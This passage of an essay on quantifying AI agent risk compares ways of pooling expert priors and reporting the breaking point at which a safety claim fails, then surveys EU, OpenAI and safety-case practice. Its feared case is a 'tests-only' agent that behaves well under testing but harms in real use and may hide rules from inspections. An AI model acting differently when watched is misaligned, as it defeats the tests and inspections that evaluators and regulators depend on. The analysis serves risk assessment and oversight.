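Many organisations would rather combine their experts' opinions into one figure. That figure depends heavily on the method they use, even if they give equal weight to the three priors from the running example (uniform, Jeffreys and 90% at zero).

| Method | Harm on the next task after 10,000 clean ones |
|---|---|
| Update each prior, then average the answers | 1 in 20,000 |
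| Average the priors, then update | 1 in 3.1 million |
| Take the geometric mean of the priors, then update | 1 in 12,000 |
| Keep the whole spread | 1 in 900 million to 1 in 10,002 |

The first two methods give results that differ by a factor of about 150 only because they average at different times. If the experts pool before testing, Bayes' rule gives the most weight to whoever predicted the clean record best, so the optimist gets 99.4% of it. If they pool afterwards, the optimist keeps one third. A regulator with a limit of one in a million would approve the agent if the experts pooled before testing but reject it if they pooled afterwards.

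The geometric mean multiplies the three weights that each theory receives, takes the cube root and rescales the results to sum to one. It gives the same answer whether the experts pool before or after testing, which is an advantage. But if any expert gives a theory zero weight, its pooled weight is also zero. The optimist's 90% on perfect safety disappears because the other two priors give that theory zero weight.

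Pooled estimates also depend on which experts are included. Suppose a fourth expert joins who is certain of the tests-only theory. An ordinary average of the four priors now puts the probability of harm on the first real task at 52%, because the newcomer predicted the clean tests perfectly. The geometric mean gives no answer, because no theory has support from all four experts. The full range of estimates now reaches 100%, which at least makes it obvious that one expert holds an extreme view, whereas an average of 52% could just as easily have come from four unsure experts.

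Pooling is still reasonable when experts have similar evidence and their errors are likely to cancel out. A hospital that wants one estimate of an ordinary complication rate gains little from knowing the extremes. When experts disagree about a theory that tests can't check, we have no reason to expect their errors to cancel, and the spread of their estimates is more informative than the pooled one.

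### Nested sets and the climate panel's two scales

Another reply to the regress objection is to accept that no single edge is right and use several, each with a stated level of confidence. Suppose an assessor splits the prior not given to the tests-only theory equally between "never fails" and a uniform spread. The assessor has low confidence that the tests-only theory's prior should be at most 1 in 10,000, medium confidence in a limit of 1 in 1,000, and high confidence in a limit of 1 in 100. After 10,000 clean tests, the upper ends of the failure probability on the first real task are 2 in 10,000, 2 in 1,000 and 2 in 100, respectively.

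A regulator can then require more confidence when the stakes are higher. Low confidence in a limit of 1 in 1,000 might be enough for a mistake that someone can reverse in an afternoon, so the agent would pass. The regulator would require high confidence if the harm were irreversible, and the same agent would fail.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already uses separate scales for likelihood and confidence. On the likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. The confidence scale runs from very low to very high and depends on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. A finding can therefore come with both a probability and a warning that the support for it is weak.

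Someone still has to decide where the nested sets' boundaries lie, such as where medium confidence ends. If the assessor settled this by assigning numbers to the confidence levels, the sets would reduce to a single prior again. The benefit is mostly procedural, because a regulator can publish the rule linking stakes to confidence before any company applies, when nobody yet knows which boundary will decide which case.

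### Reporting the breaking point

An assessor can also leave the weight of the feared theory open and report how large it would have to be to overturn the claim. The calculation is short. Write *L* for the limit, *m* for the probability that the rest of the prior gave to the clean record, and *p* for the probability of harm that the rest now gives to the first real task. If the tests-only agent causes harm in every real task, the claim fails once the prior odds on that theory exceed

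*m*(*L* − *p*) / (1 − *L*).

For a limit of 1 in 1,000 and 10,000 clean tests, the breaking points are:

| Rest of the prior | Probability it gave to the clean record | Weight on the tests-only theory that breaks the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 in 10,001 | 9 in 100 million |
| Jeffreys | 1 in 177 | 5 in a million |
| 1% never fails, 99% uniform | 1 in 99 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50% never fails, 50% uniform | 50% | 5 in 10,000 |
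| 90% never fails, 10% uniform | 90% | 9 in 10,000 |

The breaking point varies by a factor of 10,000 across the rows, even though the feared theory is the same in each, because the competing theories differ in how well they explain the clean record. Predictions for the next task differ only by a factor of two between the uniform and Jeffreys priors, but their breaking points differ by a factor of 60.

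An assessor who reports only "the bound holds unless the tests-only theory has a weight above 9 in 10,000" therefore hides the more important assumption. The report has to include the whole table, or at least the rows that the parties defend.

Where "never fails", the theory that the agent never causes harm, has substantial weight, the table reduces to one ratio. The claim fails if the tests-only theory is more than about a thousandth as probable as "never fails". People can argue usefully about this ratio, though not about 9 in 100 million. They can ask how often training has produced agents that behave differently when tested, or whether this agent can recognise a test at all.

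The breaking point also helps show which evidence is worth gathering. If the rest of the prior is uniform, going from 10,000 to 100,000 clean tests makes the claim more fragile, lowering the breaking point to about 1 in 100 million. If 90% of the rest is on "never fails", the extra tests change nothing. The hidden-rule inspection from the earlier example helps much more. If the agent passes it, the breaking point in the last row rises from 9 in 10,000 to about 85 in 10,000. Passing three such inspections would raise it to about 44% if their errors were independent, and the claim would then hold under nearly any critic's prior. But the errors may well not be independent, because an agent that can hide a rule from one inspection can perhaps hide it from all of them.

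This reply handles the regress better than the others because it requires no edge for the feared theory. It doesn't end the regress, since someone still chooses the rows, and an assessor can calculate a breaking point only for a theory somebody has thought of.

### What decisions rest on now

AI companies and their regulators mostly don't use a probability of harm. In the European Union, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is the main guide, and signing it is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign define tiers of risk for each serious danger, mainly in terms of what a model can do, and explain why staying within those tiers makes the risk acceptable. They have to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the estimate can be a word like "moderate" or "unlikely". They also add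 a safety margin for problems such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, and the code lets them choose its size.

Companies decide what level of risk is acceptable but have to fix their criteria in advance, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. This prevents a company from changing its criteria after seeing the result, but not from choosing convenient ones to begin with.

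The code requires each company to describe a kind of breaking point: the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. A company could do this in words, but it could also submit a table like the one above. The code also lists high-assurance quantitative guarantees as an example of a safety measure, so it allows the kind of bound that Dalrymple and colleagues want.

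Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these obligations since 2 August 2026 and sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, objects that companies partly set the definitions the Office enforces. They decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public list of such choices, which companies would have to fill in but could answer as they liked. A company's choice of prior would fit naturally on that list.

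OpenAI also states its rules in words. Its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) allows the release of a highly capable model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. An internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model in the "Critical" tier for cybersecurity for the first time. A model belongs in this tier if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The tier triggers stronger safeguards without anyone calculating the chance of harm.

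In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The review covers both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI relies on several layers of protection in case one fails. Anthropic also rated risk in words that month, calling the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its model Claude Mythos 5.2 "low".

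OpenAI also wants companies to write safety cases before major training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says they are common in nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" but says that matching the rigour of those industries will be hard, because each level of capability brings new complexity.

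Under the same guidelines, several senior managers would review each safety case and any one of them could veto the run, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report. This applies the worst-case rule to people, since training goes ahead only if the most worried reviewer accepts it, and the reviewers don't have to agree on a prior. The range of priors that count is then set by the opinions of whoever holds those jobs, all of whom work for the company that wants the model.

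### Putting a number on a safety case

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to work out how confident a reader should be in such an argument. They examined one part of a published safety case about cyberattacks, the claim that people could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. That claim rests on seven components, all of which must hold.

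In an illustrative calculation, the three main pieces of evidence had probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%, and multiplying the probabilities of all seven components gave a confidence of about 20%. Multiplication assumes that the components fail independently. The more cautious method subtracts the sum of the doubts from 100%, which gives the lowest possible confidence however the failures are linked. Here the doubts added up to more than 100%, so the lowest possible confidence was zero. To reach 95% by either method, each of the seven components would need a probability of about 99.3%, or over 99.9% if there were 70 components.

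Barrett and colleagues think such figures will be extremely hard to justify, even for this fragment. They are more hopeful about independent arguments for the same claim, because one can fail without undermining the others. They also suggest having language models play a panel of experts, so that others can repeat the estimates. Repeatable estimates are easier to audit, but copies of one model may share a prior, and whoever writes the instructions has some influence over that prior.

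Barrett and colleagues separate the probability stated in a claim from the confidence in the argument for it, much as the climate panel does. A developer can claim that a system poses no risk, which is hard to support, or that the chance of damage above a stated sum is below a stated percentage, which may be easier. A developer who reports only the probability can look good by making a strong claim on a weak argument.

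Aviation and nuclear power have numerical targets. Airliners have the billion-hour limit, and American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Testing can't establish the airliner figure, so engineers follow a standard that prescribes how much checking each level of danger requires, and regulators accept that work as support for the number. In effect, the standard contains the profession's shared prior about what careful engineering achieves, and decades of accident records have given engineers chances to correct it. Barrett and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no such standard, so each developer has to decide how much assurance is enough.

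AIGI (2025), an Oxford research group, argues that a numerical limit is useful because naming an unacceptable level of risk forces people to decide how much they will accept. In a thesis for the British Safeguarded AI programme, Ammann asks who those people should be. Ammann calls for ways for the groups that a system affects to deliberate over acceptable risks, and for bargaining methods that work even when the groups' preferences are only partly known.

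Deliberation is better suited to setting the risk limit than to choosing the prior. People who live below a dam have a strong claim to decide whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flood is tolerable, and they can legitimately settle that by a vote, but a vote can't show whether an agent behaves well only in tests. To judge that, the regulator needs people who know how such agents fail, including some whom the developer did not choose, and it needs to record their names and reasons next to the breaking points.
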